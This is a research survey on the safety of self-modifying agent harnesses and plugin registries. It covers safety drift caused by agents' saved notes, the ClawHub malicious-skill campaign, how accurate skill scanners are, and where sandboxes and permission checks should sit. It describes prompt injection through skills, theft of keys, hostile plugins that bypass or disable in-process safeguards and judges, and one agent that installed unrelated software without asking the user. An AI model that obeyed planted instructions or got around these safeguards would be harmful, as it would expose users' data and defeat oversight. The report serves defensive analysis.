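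With 400 practice tasks, each SWE-bench round takes 400 + 8 × 20 = 560 runs, so 15 rounds take 8,400 runs. Per run, PluginRSI used 7.5% more input tokens and 19.8% more output tokens than Meta-Harness. Its harnesses grew to about 1,300 lines of code, compared with 400 for Meta-Harness, so reviewers have more to read.

With Kimi K3, removing either half of the method lowered the SWE-bench score, from 69% to 57% without new plugins and to 59% without the step that recombines them. Starting with only the four basic plugins lowered it by only 2 points.

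A sample of 20 tasks is a weak test of a single plugin. Liu and Han found that 13% of outcomes on hard coding tasks changed between repeated runs. At that rate, a plugin with no effect would still appear to improve the harness about 36% of the time. The library grew from 75 to 132 plugins, so 57 of the 120 candidates passed, and many of those may do nothing useful. The later test on all 400 tasks gives some protection against this, but it measures only whether the harness solves more tasks.

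### Does yesterday's safety test still apply?

A safety test covers one configuration, and the agent may have a different one the next day. Testing each change separately can miss unsafe combinations. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found changes that were safe alone but unsafe together. In their simplest example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the listed bank accounts, and another adds an account to the list. Bob gains access to the new account only when both updates are made.

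One study used existing methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. For each pair of updates, it ran the original harness, the harness with each update alone, and the harness with both. It counted a failure with both updates only if the other three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with each update alone.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe only with all three updates |
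|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

So these failures do happen, including the kind that testing every pair would miss. Their rates vary too much between benchmarks to predict how often they would happen in ordinary use, and all the results come from one model, Qwen3-32B.

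As with plugins, an agent's saved items can form too many combinations to test them all. An agent with ten saved items of each of three types has 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations of two or three items of different types, and one more item adds 120. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks only the combinations active in the current run, just before the agent acts. It cut the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark and checked between 20% and 34% of proposed actions.

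### What happens to safeguards when only the score counts?

A search that keeps whatever solves the most tasks gives no advantage to a harness with an approval gate, because a gate can only delay or stop a run. This concern is mostly theoretical so far, as there seems to be no published case of a search removing a permission check to raise its score. Neither Meta-Harness nor PluginRSI measured safety, and PluginRSI's instructions put the model, the runtime and the test program off limits to the proposer.

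The closest measurement is of the security of code that agents write, not of how the agents themselves behave. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) reports searches that rewarded only working code. Security rose slightly on the tasks used in the searches, but on unfamiliar tasks it fell by 3.4 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. Those drops amount to about one task in 30 and two in 28, so they are weak evidence of harm.

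The same study gives stronger evidence that a search can improve security if security is one of its goals. Harmony Harness scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from the best results so far:

g(H) = max over j of λⱼ(zⱼ − fⱼ(H)).

Here fⱼ(H) is harness H's score on goal j, zⱼ is the best score any harness has reached on that goal, and λⱼ is the goal's weight. The value g is H's largest weighted shortfall from those best scores, so lower is better, and a harness can lower its g only by improving on the goal where that shortfall is largest. Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for working code and 90% for security, and both weights are ½. Harness A scores 80% and 68%, and harness B scores 70% and 76%. A has the higher average, 74% against 73%, but its largest weighted shortfall is 11 points and B's is 7, so the search ranks B higher.

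On the tasks used for the search, this rule raised security from 56.7% to 93.3%. A weighted average reached 73.3%, and a fixed minimum for security reached only 60.0%, because a search with a fixed minimum doesn't reward further security gains once a harness meets it. On the unfamiliar tasks, Harmony Harness still improved security by 20.0 and 10.7 points, although other parts of its design may have contributed.

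Yu and colleagues also found that better harnesses often improved results on both goals. An approval gate is a harder case because it may prevent an agent from finishing a task.

Two other searches consider both safety and usefulness. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a search that edits an agent's safety instructions and skills in response to its failures. It rejects any edit that makes the agent less safe, less able to do harmless tasks, or more prone to errors such as invalid tool calls. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that alternates between developing harnesses and developing attacks. It builds only on harnesses that still complete their tasks, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

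### Harmful changes that persist

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from agents that save notes about their work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then measured how often the agents acted harmfully in three safety tests. The rate rose for every model in every test. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

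When the agents kept adding notes during use, the rate rose early and stayed above its starting level. The notes mostly described how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. To check whether a longer context explained the increase, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 38% with these instructions, compared with 51% with the notes. Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse more harmless requests.

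Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested a less innocent case, in which the memory already contains misleading entries and a simulated user praises risky shortcuts. Nine models faced three rounds of related questions and tasks. Their individual results give these average rates of unsafe responses:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With biased praise | 75.4% | 84.9% | 87.8% |
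| Without it | 75.9% | 79.6% | 79.8% |

Some averages in the paper's text differ from these, including 71.6% for the first round with biased praise. The rise between rounds overstates the drift because the later tasks seem to be harder. In the tests with tools, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78.3% to 89.2% even without memory. Comparing the two conditions within round 3 avoids that problem and shows an 8-point effect from biased praise.

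Xie and colleagues also found that letting an agent change its memory can make it safer. On the question tasks without biased praise, tools for correcting memory entries and searching the web cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe responses in round 3 from 55% to 14%.

Both studies tested memory, so the results probably apply better to Hermes Agent's skills, which are also text, than to plugins. An agent could also lose a safety rule when it tidies its memory to improve performance. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that later versions of the agent would then have no record that the rule existed. There is still little direct evidence about this risk.

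### The advantages of separate plugins

Developers can also improve an agent by training its model further, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody can tell what a change in the weights will do by reading it. Lee and colleagues point out that a harness that has merely memorised its test tasks is easier to catch than a model that has done so, because the special cases are visible in the harness's code.

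Plugins also make changes easier to compare and remove. In PluginRSI, every new plugin has a version number and a record of its sources and the version it came from. The researchers also test each new plugin with the rest of the harness held fixed. If a plugin causes trouble, a developer can go back to the previous version and keep the other improvements. Restoring an old copy of a model's weights, by contrast, normally discards everything the model has learned since.

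These advantages have limits. Unloading a plugin can't reverse its effects outside the harness or remove skills the agent wrote while using the plugin. A reader may also understand every line of two plugins and still miss what they do together, as in the example of Bob and the bank account.

### Which changes should a person review?

In their paper on Cordis, Shi, Zhang and Cui expect future harnesses to modify themselves continuously and "with limited or no human oversight". They cite this as a reason to make changes reversible and warn that a faulty change could disable the process needed to recover from it. That risk is a good reason to require review of at least some changes.

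Reviewing every change is unrealistic, because an agent can write a small plugin in minutes and many users can't read code. It would make more sense to base review on how much a change can affect and how long it lasts. An agent could try a new plugin for one session without review if the plugin runs in a sandbox with no access to private data. Keeping the plugin for later sessions could require the user's approval, and sharing it with other people's agents could require someone else's. Changes to the loop, the permission rules or the session log should always need review, as should any new way to send data out.

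By this standard, the automatic searches are the easiest to supervise, even though they make the most changes. Their candidates run on benchmark tasks, so only a harness that someone plans to use needs human review. Shi, Miao and colleagues recommend code review and suitable permissions before anyone uses the results outside a benchmark. Hermes Agent is harder to supervise because it changes during ordinary work.

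Reviewing changes one at a time would not have caught the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because each note was harmless. Someone has to repeat the safety tests on the whole agent as changes accumulate. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each change to a harness like a code change in a safety-critical system. That would mean running a fixed set of tests that the agent has not seen, releasing the change to a few users first, and keeping a way to undo it.

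## How safe are the plugins that strangers publish?

The first full audit of ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, found in February 2026 that 12% of its skills were malicious. Estimates from other early audits ranged from 2% to 17%. ClawHub has since added several scanners, but their results conflict too often to determine how many malicious skills remain. There is much less evidence about plugins for DeepSeek Harness, which are npm packages.

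### What an installation grants

Like Pi's extensions, DeepSeek Harness plugins run with the user's session, keys and files, according to the PyPI page for *dshpkg*, a third-party tool for auditing such plugins. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) similarly warns that installing a Claude Code plugin gives a stranger's code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables.

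A skill works mainly through text that the model reads. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only 10% of 67,453 ClawHub skills. Text can still do harm, because the model may follow it using any tool the agent has. If the online shop's programmer installs a skill for weekly sales reports whose last step is to send the customer list to an outside address, the agent can do so with the shop's own tools. A malicious skill can also act through accounts that the agent is already logged in to, according to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks.

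Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that once a user approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated the problem by running ransomware through a skill. The skill format doesn't require the restrictions that applied to ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024. Those plugins ran on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations in a published list, and had to pass a review.

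Harness plugins also share the risks of ordinary package registries. An npm package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, in early 2026. The attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that fetched a remote-control program during installation. The attack reached some computers that ran OpenClaw.

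Skills add a risk that npm packages ordinarily lack, because a skill's author can also give instructions to a model with access to the user's keys. The attack may begin before installation, as in the HarnessRisk cases where package descriptions contained planted instructions.

### Why instructions are harder to scan than code

Code can do harm only through certain operations, such as running a command or opening a network connection, so a scanner can search for those operations. Attackers can disguise them, but the list is fairly short. No similar list exists for instructions, because an author can phrase the same request in countless ways. Searching for suspicious words doesn't help much because they are so common. Koc and colleagues found language about sensitive data, or about operations that could leak it, in about 80% of ClawHub skills.

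Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on facts outside the skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that summarises a spreadsheet and then uploads it to an outside address for "validation". The upload could be theft or a service the user chose. Scanners also mistake harmless behaviour for harmful behaviour. One blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is an ordinary way to log in.

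Rules designed for code do badly at detecting attacks written in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues tested two scanners on 93 malicious skills that contain such attacks. Using rules alone, one scanner caught 7.5% of the skills and the other caught 11.8%. With help from the language model Qwen3.6, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%, respectively.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ClawHub's own checks. The antivirus service VirusTotal flagged none of the 19 malicious skills that used prompt injection, meaning text that takes control of the agent, and ClawHub's ClawScan flagged three. Of the 27 that worked by running commands, VirusTotal flagged nine and ClawScan flagged 13.

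### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, with almost no security review. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

The security company Koi disclosed the attacks on 1 February, after auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub (Koi, 2026). An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and a researcher checked every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

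The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Most had professional-looking instructions that told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The main campaign worked by deceiving people, and an approval gate in the harness can't stop a user from running a malicious program by hand. A few skills attacked more directly. One, disguised as a weather tool, sent out a file containing the agent's access keys.

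By 3 February, the project had removed the reported skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's full history. Twelve accounts had published them, and two of those accounts had published 1,067 (90%). Another account's 60 packages were still online, with 14,285 downloads.

ClawHub then added a report button and began hiding any skill that three users had reported. On 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, it announced that VirusTotal would scan its skills. OpenClaw explained that ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the skill isn't there, VirusTotal's language model analyses the whole package. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw acknowledged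 that malicious instructions written in ordinary language would not match any virus signature.

These measures did not end the problem. *MalSkills* (March 2026) describes a scanner that flagged 620 skills in seven registries. Two researchers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. Nobody had previously disclosed 262 of these, which were in three registries, including ClawHub, that already ran or claimed to run security checks. Li and colleagues report a later campaign that ran throughout July and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

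### Why the counts differ

The best-known counts are Koi's 341 and 824 and Antiy's 1,184. They don't form a rising total, because Antiy published its figure on 5 February, eleven days before Koi raised its count to 824. Koi's count more than doubled between its two reports, but the registry nearly quadrupled, from 2,857 skills to over 10,700.

The two companies also counted different things. Koi audited the skills it found on the registry, while Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after the clean-up, which gives 34%, therefore doesn't yield the share of skills that were malicious at any point in time.

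Copies also inflate some counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand, and counts a skill again if someone republished it under another name. The researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Yang and colleagues started with 703 malicious skills from public registries, and only 193 remained after they removed duplicates.

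Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed those 193 skills and confirmed malicious intent in 148, and in 95 of 157 from another published collection. The rest were harmless, risky without being malicious, or impossible to judge. These differences may explain why *ClawdPwned* identified 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) as likely malicious, while Unit 42 cites an estimate of about 17% from the same period by the security company Bitdefender.

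For someone about to install a skill, the most useful figure is the share of available skills that are malicious. The number of accounts publishing them is a better indicator of how many attackers there were. ClawHavoc was small by that measure, since a dozen accounts were enough to flood the registry with malicious skills.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared three kinds of scanner on the latest versions of 67,453 skills, which they collected on 31 May 2026:

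| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns in text and code | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 | 48.7% |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 (1.31%) were flagged by all three. Those 468 are 0.69% of all skills.

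The 81.9% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because SkillSpector flagged so many more skills than the others. Even if every skill flagged by VirusTotal or static analysis had also been on SkillSpector's list, SkillSpector would have been alone on at least

32,856 − (5,225 + 4,434) = 23,197

skills, or 71% of the total. The scanners could therefore never have brought the single-scanner share below 71%. Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure, but at between 0.045 and 0.082 for each pair, it also shows very little agreement beyond chance.

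Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that uses the scanner results and other information. It labeled 206 skills "malicious" and 25,504 "suspicious". VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the malicious group and 13% of the suspicious group, while SkillSpector had flagged 7% and 75%, respectively. SkillSpector often warns about how much a skill could do, even if its author is honest. For example, it gave its highest risk score, 100, to a skill that openly copies meeting notes to local files.

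These results don't show the true rate of malicious skills. The 52.8% of skills with at least one flag include many harmless ones, so that figure is probably far too high. The 0.69% that all three scanners flagged could leave out most attacks, and it isn't a safe minimum because all three scanners can make the same mistake. ClawHub judged 206 skills malicious, and 50 of them had no flag from any scanner. ClawHub's figure of 0.3% depends on a language model's judgement, and people have not checked the verdicts systematically.

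For this reason, Koc and colleagues decline to estimate a rate. A reliable estimate would need experts to review a random sample that includes skills no scanner flagged. The researchers have a stake in the subject because they work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA.

### How accurate is each scanner?

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. They checked the labels of the skills from public registries by hand and kept the original labels for those that researchers had written as tests. This table shows some of the results:

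| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 92.6% | 0% | None |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% | None |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | $0.0004 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | $0.55 |
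| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% | $0.51 |

The 92.6% miss rate applies only to ClawHub's rule-based scanner. The registry also uses SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and VirusTotal, so its combined miss rate is probably much lower.

skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall balance, but even its 6.3% false alarm rate is a problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious. The scanner would catch 93 of the 100 malicious skills and block about 624 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 93 of its 717 alarms, or 13%, would be correct. Users who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. On ClawHub itself, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected.

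Scanners that use language models often detect evidence of an attack but then classify it as harmless or out of scope. This accounts for 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses and 151 of skill-vetter's 177. Revising skill-vetter's instructions improved its accuracy in eight of nine tests, so at least some of these errors can be fixed.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. Hossain and colleagues ran the same checks on the same skills with four models, and the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. A registry that switches to a cheaper model may therefore need to retest its scanner.

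### Plugins for DeepSeek Harness

If the 60% share mentioned earlier applies to all 1.54 million users on 4 November, about 920,000 people had built or installed at least one of DeepSeek Harness's roughly 35,000 plugins. Amplifying notes that nobody has independently audited DeepSeek's figures.

Installing a plugin has become easier. Since 29 September, users of the desktop app have been able to install one by typing its npm package name into a plugin page, according to IT Home. The page shows the plugin's description and source, and lets the user disable or uninstall it. In its README, DeepSeek recommends that developers add a "dsh-plugin" tag on GitHub to make their plugins easier to find.

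No review or signature check seems to be required for these plugins so far. The *dshpkg* page says that nobody checks what a plugin does before installation, although its developers promote an audit tool and may benefit from that claim. In August, Agentpedia advised anyone who needed signed extensions to wait. npm lets developers pin packages to exact versions, but DeepSeek does not appear to require this for plugins.

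DeepSeek has said it will improve plugin security, IT Home reported on 5 November. Its planned marketplace still had no launch date on 9 November, according to Exame. DeepSeek also plans to give plugin authors free tokens, technical help and publicity, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*. Those incentives will probably attract more plugins, so it would be safer to put the security checks in place first.

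The scanner results above may not apply to these plugins, because the scanners were tested on skills. Since plugins are mostly code, scanners may find known malware in them more easily. But a plugin can also rewrite the model's instructions, and one that does so through the harness's normal interfaces may look like any other plugin.

### What each defence stops, and what it costs

Checking publishers' identities makes it harder for an attacker to return under a new name. It would have slowed ClawHavoc, which needed only a few recently created accounts. Upload limits would have slowed it too. With a limit of ten new skills per account per day, the seven accounts that published 386 malicious skills on 31 January could have published at most 70. Attackers can respond to upload limits by opening more accounts, and identity checks discourage hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.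 Known publishers can also make mistakes. Koc and colleagues describe a television remote-control skill from a known OpenClaw maintainer that could accept commands through poorly disclosed channels.

A digital signature shows that a package came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. Signing protects users if someone alters the package on the registry or a copy of it elsewhere. It might also have stopped the Axios attack if the maintainer had kept the signing key apart from the stolen credentials. A signature doesn't show that the code is safe. Publishers also have to protect their keys and replace lost ones. Koc and colleagues list signing as a proposed step that ClawHub had not yet implemented. Kapner wrote in August that Claude Code's plugin marketplace had no code signing or central vetting.

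Pinning a version means installing one exact release until the user chooses another. This protects existing users from malicious updates, which the Axios attacker used to reach people who already trusted the library. But it also stops security fixes from arriving automatically, and it doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious or downloads other code later. For example, the scan report shown with ClawHub's *Use DeepSeek TUI CLI as an autonomous code assistant* warns that the skill tells users to install another program without specifying its version.

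Declared permissions let users see when a weather skill, for example, lists access to their password files. Scanners can also compare the declared permissions with what the skill actually does. But Li and colleagues point out that the skill standard doesn't require a harness to enforce these declarations, so a dishonest author can leave a permission out. Enforcement has to come from something the skill or plugin can't change. Honest authors also have to keep their lists accurate, and users may approve long lists without reading them.

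Scanning is cheap enough to use on every upload. Checking 85,130 skills once would cost about $100 with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, or about $47,000 with AI-Infra-Guard and GPT-5.4, based on the costs Yang and colleagues measured. Reviewing the false alarms would probably cost more. If nearly all the skills were harmless, skill-vetter would wrongly block about 5,300 of them.

A warning also has to reach the agent. Hossain and colleagues tested a skill that two scanners had marked as suspicious. The skill was described as handling routine updates. The agent used it without asking the user and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights. A harness could prevent this by checking the scan result before it loads a skill.

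Removing skills after users report them takes little effort and protects people who have not yet installed them. But it depends on someone noticing the harm. A rule that hides a skill after three reports also lets three people hide a competitor's harmless skill. Removing a skill from the registry doesn't remove it from users' computers or recover stolen data. After ClawHavoc, Antiy advised OpenClaw users to delete malicious skills and replace all related passwords and access tokens.

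## Where must permissions and sandboxes sit so that a plugin cannot weaken them?

A limit on a plugin has to be enforced from outside the process the plugin runs in, and neither the plugin nor the agent can have write access to the limit's settings. The operating system, a separate machine or an outside account can enforce such a limit. Checks inside the harness still catch mistakes and many planted instructions, but they can't stop hostile code running in the same process.

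The problem comes from the plugin-first design. DeepSeek lists sandboxes among the parts that a developer can swap in configuration. Tensorlake, a sandbox provider, uses this to move an agent's work off the user's computer. Its configuration bundle disables the DeepSeek Harness plugins that run commands and sandbox file access on the host, and inserts its own plugins in their place. That change probably makes the user safer, but another bundle could use the same mechanism to insert a sandbox with no restrictions.

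To see what a hostile plugin could do, suppose that a request has to pass several limits, and let Aᵢ be the set of actions that limit i allows. The agent can do only what every limit allows, which is the intersection

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

A plugin that can rewrite or bypass limit i in effect replaces Aᵢ with the set of all actions. At worst, it can then take any action allowed by all the limits it cannot rewrite or bypass. In the online shop, the harness might allow access only to the code folder, while the programmer's account can open every file in the home folder, including the customer list. The harness's limit keeps an honest plugin in the code folder, but a hostile plugin that bypasses this limit can read the customer list, because only the account's limit remains.

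### Six places to put a limit

The table starts with the limits closest to the model and moves outward:

| Where the limit sits | Who can change it | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Anyone who can add text to the context, including plugin and skill authors | Nothing by itself; the model has to follow it |
| A plugin | The user, other plugins in the same process, and an agent that can edit the configuration | The full request and often the conversation behind it |
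| The harness's kernel | Whoever installs the harness, and hostile code in the same process | Which plugin uses which service |
| The operating system | The computer's administrator, and for some settings the user | Files, programs and network connections, but not the reason for using them |
| A separate machine or account | Its owner | The requests that reach it |
| The model provider | The provider | The text of each model call, but not what the harness does with the reply |

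Instructions can fail even without an attacker. In November 2026, Starry Hope told an agent in DeepSeek Harness not to print tokens or keys. The agent ran a command to find a browser window, and the output included the login token for the harness's web page.

A permission plugin has much more information than the operating system, so it can compare a request to send an email with what the user asked for. But other plugins may be able to interfere with it. An OpenCode plugin can answer a pending permission request itself. In a harness whose user interface is also a plugin, hostile code could change what the approval window displays, so that a person approves one action and the harness carries out another.

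The operating system applies its limits to a program whatever the model or the plugins do. But it can't distinguish a legitimate use of a file from a harmful one. If the agent is allowed to read the customer list to prepare a sales report, the operating system will also let it read the list for an attacker.

A server outside the agent's computer can enforce narrower rules through the account it gives the agent. For example, a shop's database server could give the agent an account that can read orders but not delete them. This limit holds even if an attacker takes over the agent's whole computer, unless the attacker also finds the password of a more powerful account on it.

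A model provider can refuse a request, limit spending or close an account. But a plugin can delete files directly without calling the model, so the provider cannot block the deletion. A user who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no outside provider.

A system-wide settings file can be the wrong place for a limit. Purdue University's research computing centre used to publish settings for Claude Code, Codex and three other harnesses, and described them as enforced on its clusters. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the centre withdrew the settings after testing. Users install and configure their own harnesses, and a system-wide file "does not reliably control" them. The centre now asks users to set their own permissions.

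### Access control in Cordis

Cordis puts some access control in the kernel. A plugin reaches other plugins' services through a context object and can use only those it has declared under `inject`. The order-lookup plugin shown earlier declares only `tools`, so Cordis would raise an error if the plugin tried to use the file service through its context. In the Cordis paper, Shi and colleagues compare this to capability-based security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource.

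Because each plugin declares its services in advance, an operator can review the list when the plugin loads, before its code runs. A plugin that formats dates but requests the shell service would stand out. However, the list doesn't show how a plugin will use a service. A plugin that declares the database service might read one order or delete all of them.

The `intercept` setting described earlier allows finer control, such as read-only access to the database. Shi and colleagues also suggest using it to limit the paths that a plugin may read or write through the file service. An operator could tighten these limits during a run if a plugin began to behave suspiciously. The plugin that provides the service has to check the limits on every call, so a "read-only" setting has no effect if the database plugin's author has not written that check.

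These controls work only if plugins go through Cordis. Shi and colleagues warn that a malicious plugin with access to the host runtime can reach the underlying objects directly, bypassing the checks. In Node.js, the program that runs DeepSeek Harness, code can ordinarily import the standard file module and open a file without declaring anything to Cordis. The list of declared services therefore shows what an honest plugin needs, but a hostile plugin could do more than it declares.

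Shi and colleagues recommend running untrusted plugins inside a boundary that their code cannot cross, such as a separate language runtime, a sandboxed process or a container. A bridge passes the plugin's requests to the harness. On the harness side, the bridge is an ordinary plugin, so the operator can restrict it with declared services and `intercept`. These checks then work even against hostile code, provided that the sandbox and the bridge have no flaws. However, each call has to cross between processes, which takes longer and can fail partway, so developers have to design the services to handle delays and failures. The Koishi case study doesn't cover this arrangement.

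Ordinary programming errors are another reason not to rely on the harness alone. Early versions of DeepSeek Harness had a flaw that could be used to lift a session's limits, according to *CVE-2026-82533* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixed the flaw.

### What does the sandbox surround?

A sandbox confines only the code that runs inside it. Many descriptions of agent sandboxes concern the commands the model requests. OpenAI's *Permissions*, for example, describes a read-only profile in which the commands that Codex runs on the user's computer cannot change files. A similar sandbox in DeepSeek Harness would stop a shell command from deleting the shop's code, but a plugin in the harness process would be outside the sandbox and could delete the code. To contain plugins, the sandbox has to surround either the whole harness or each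 untrusted plugin.

In the survey of 70 agent projects described earlier, Hu also recorded how they isolated execution:

| Isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None; actions run directly on the host | 17% |
| A separate process | 45% |
| A container | 31% |
| A WebAssembly sandbox, which gives code only specified capabilities | 7% |

A separate process usually keeps the user's permissions, so 62% of the projects had no strong boundary against hostile code. Some of the other 38% may also be vulnerable to plugins, because the categories describe the type of isolation, not whether plugins run inside it.

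Hu found that some projects required no approval, some required a single confirmation, and others had written policies specifying which actions need approval, but did not publish how many projects fell into each group. Only 5% of the projects had a log designed to reveal tampering, so in most projects a hostile plugin could probably alter the record of what it had done.

Approval and isolation do different jobs. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe them as independent settings in Codex. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can access, and the approval policy determines when it must ask the user. A sandbox keeps working when the user is asleep or tired of reading prompts. Approval can catch harmful actions that the sandbox allows, such as overwriting the only copy of a file.

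### SafeHarness

The case for putting checks inside the harness is that they have more information there. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction, and the model then requests an email to a stranger. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, point out that an outside filter can inspect the request but cannot trace it back to the web page. They built a defence with four parts:

- The first part cleans incoming text. It removes hidden characters, searches for known attack phrases and has a second model strip out suspicious commands. It also labels each piece of text with its source and a level of trust.
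- The second part checks each tool request. Simple rules give the request a risk score from 0 to 1. The harness allows low-risk requests, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to a judge model. If the judge is uncertain, it considers whether the request came from the user's task or from a planted instruction.
- The third part controls tools. Each tool has one of five risk levels and needs a digital token that expires after a set time or number of uses. A cryptographic signature reveals whether someone has altered the tool's description.
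- The fourth part handles recovery. It saves copies of the agent's files and memory, and restores the latest copy when the judge confirms an attack. It also withdraws the riskiest level of tools, and gives them back after several safe actions.

These parts share information. For instance, if more than 30% of the last 20 actions broke a rule, every later request goes to the judge model, even those that would normally pass on the risk score alone.

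Lin and colleagues tested the defence on 200 tasks with five types of attack. They used three harnesses and ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, which gives six configurations. For comparison, they also tested a safety policy in the model's instructions and two kinds of filter. Averaging their results over the six configurations gives:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed safely |
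|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 41% |
| Safety policy in the instructions | 41% | 53% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 48% | 46% |
| Pattern detection and a model that reviews actions | 47% | 46% |
| SafeHarness | 30% | 60% |

SafeHarness had the lowest attack success rate in all six configurations, but nearly a third of attacks still succeeded. The safety policy beat both filters in every configuration, even though it consists of instructions, which are the easiest safeguard to remove. In the harness where a critic reviews the main agent's actions, the agent also completed slightly more attacked tasks safely with the safety policy than with SafeHarness (62.3% against 59.4% without thinking). SafeHarness blocked more there, and the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

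The tools were simulated, and the attackers did not adapt their methods to the defence. GPT-4o-mini was also both the judge inside SafeHarness and the grader of the results. If it failed to recognise an attack, it could let the attack through and then grade the run as safe, which would make SafeHarness look better than it is.

For plugins, the more important limit is Lin and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can plant text in documents, tool results, memory and tool descriptions, but cannot change the harness's code. A hostile plugin in DeepSeek Harness can change that code, so it could switch off the judge or sign its own altered tool description. SafeHarness therefore needs a sandbox around untrusted plugins for that assumption to hold.

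### ClawKeeper

In *ClawKeeper*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) protect OpenClaw with a skill containing safety rules, a plugin that checks settings and records activity, and a supervisor called the Watcher that runs in a separate process. They warn that an attacker might remove a safety skill or plugin with a single instruction, because an OpenClaw agent can uninstall it like any other.

The Watcher is a second copy of OpenClaw that does no tasks for the user. A plugin in the working agent sends the Watcher the conversation and tool requests as they happen. If the Watcher detects a danger, it signals the working agent to stop, or to pause and ask the user. In one demonstration, the Watcher stopped the run after a command failed because the agent lacked permission and the user told the agent to keep retrying silently.

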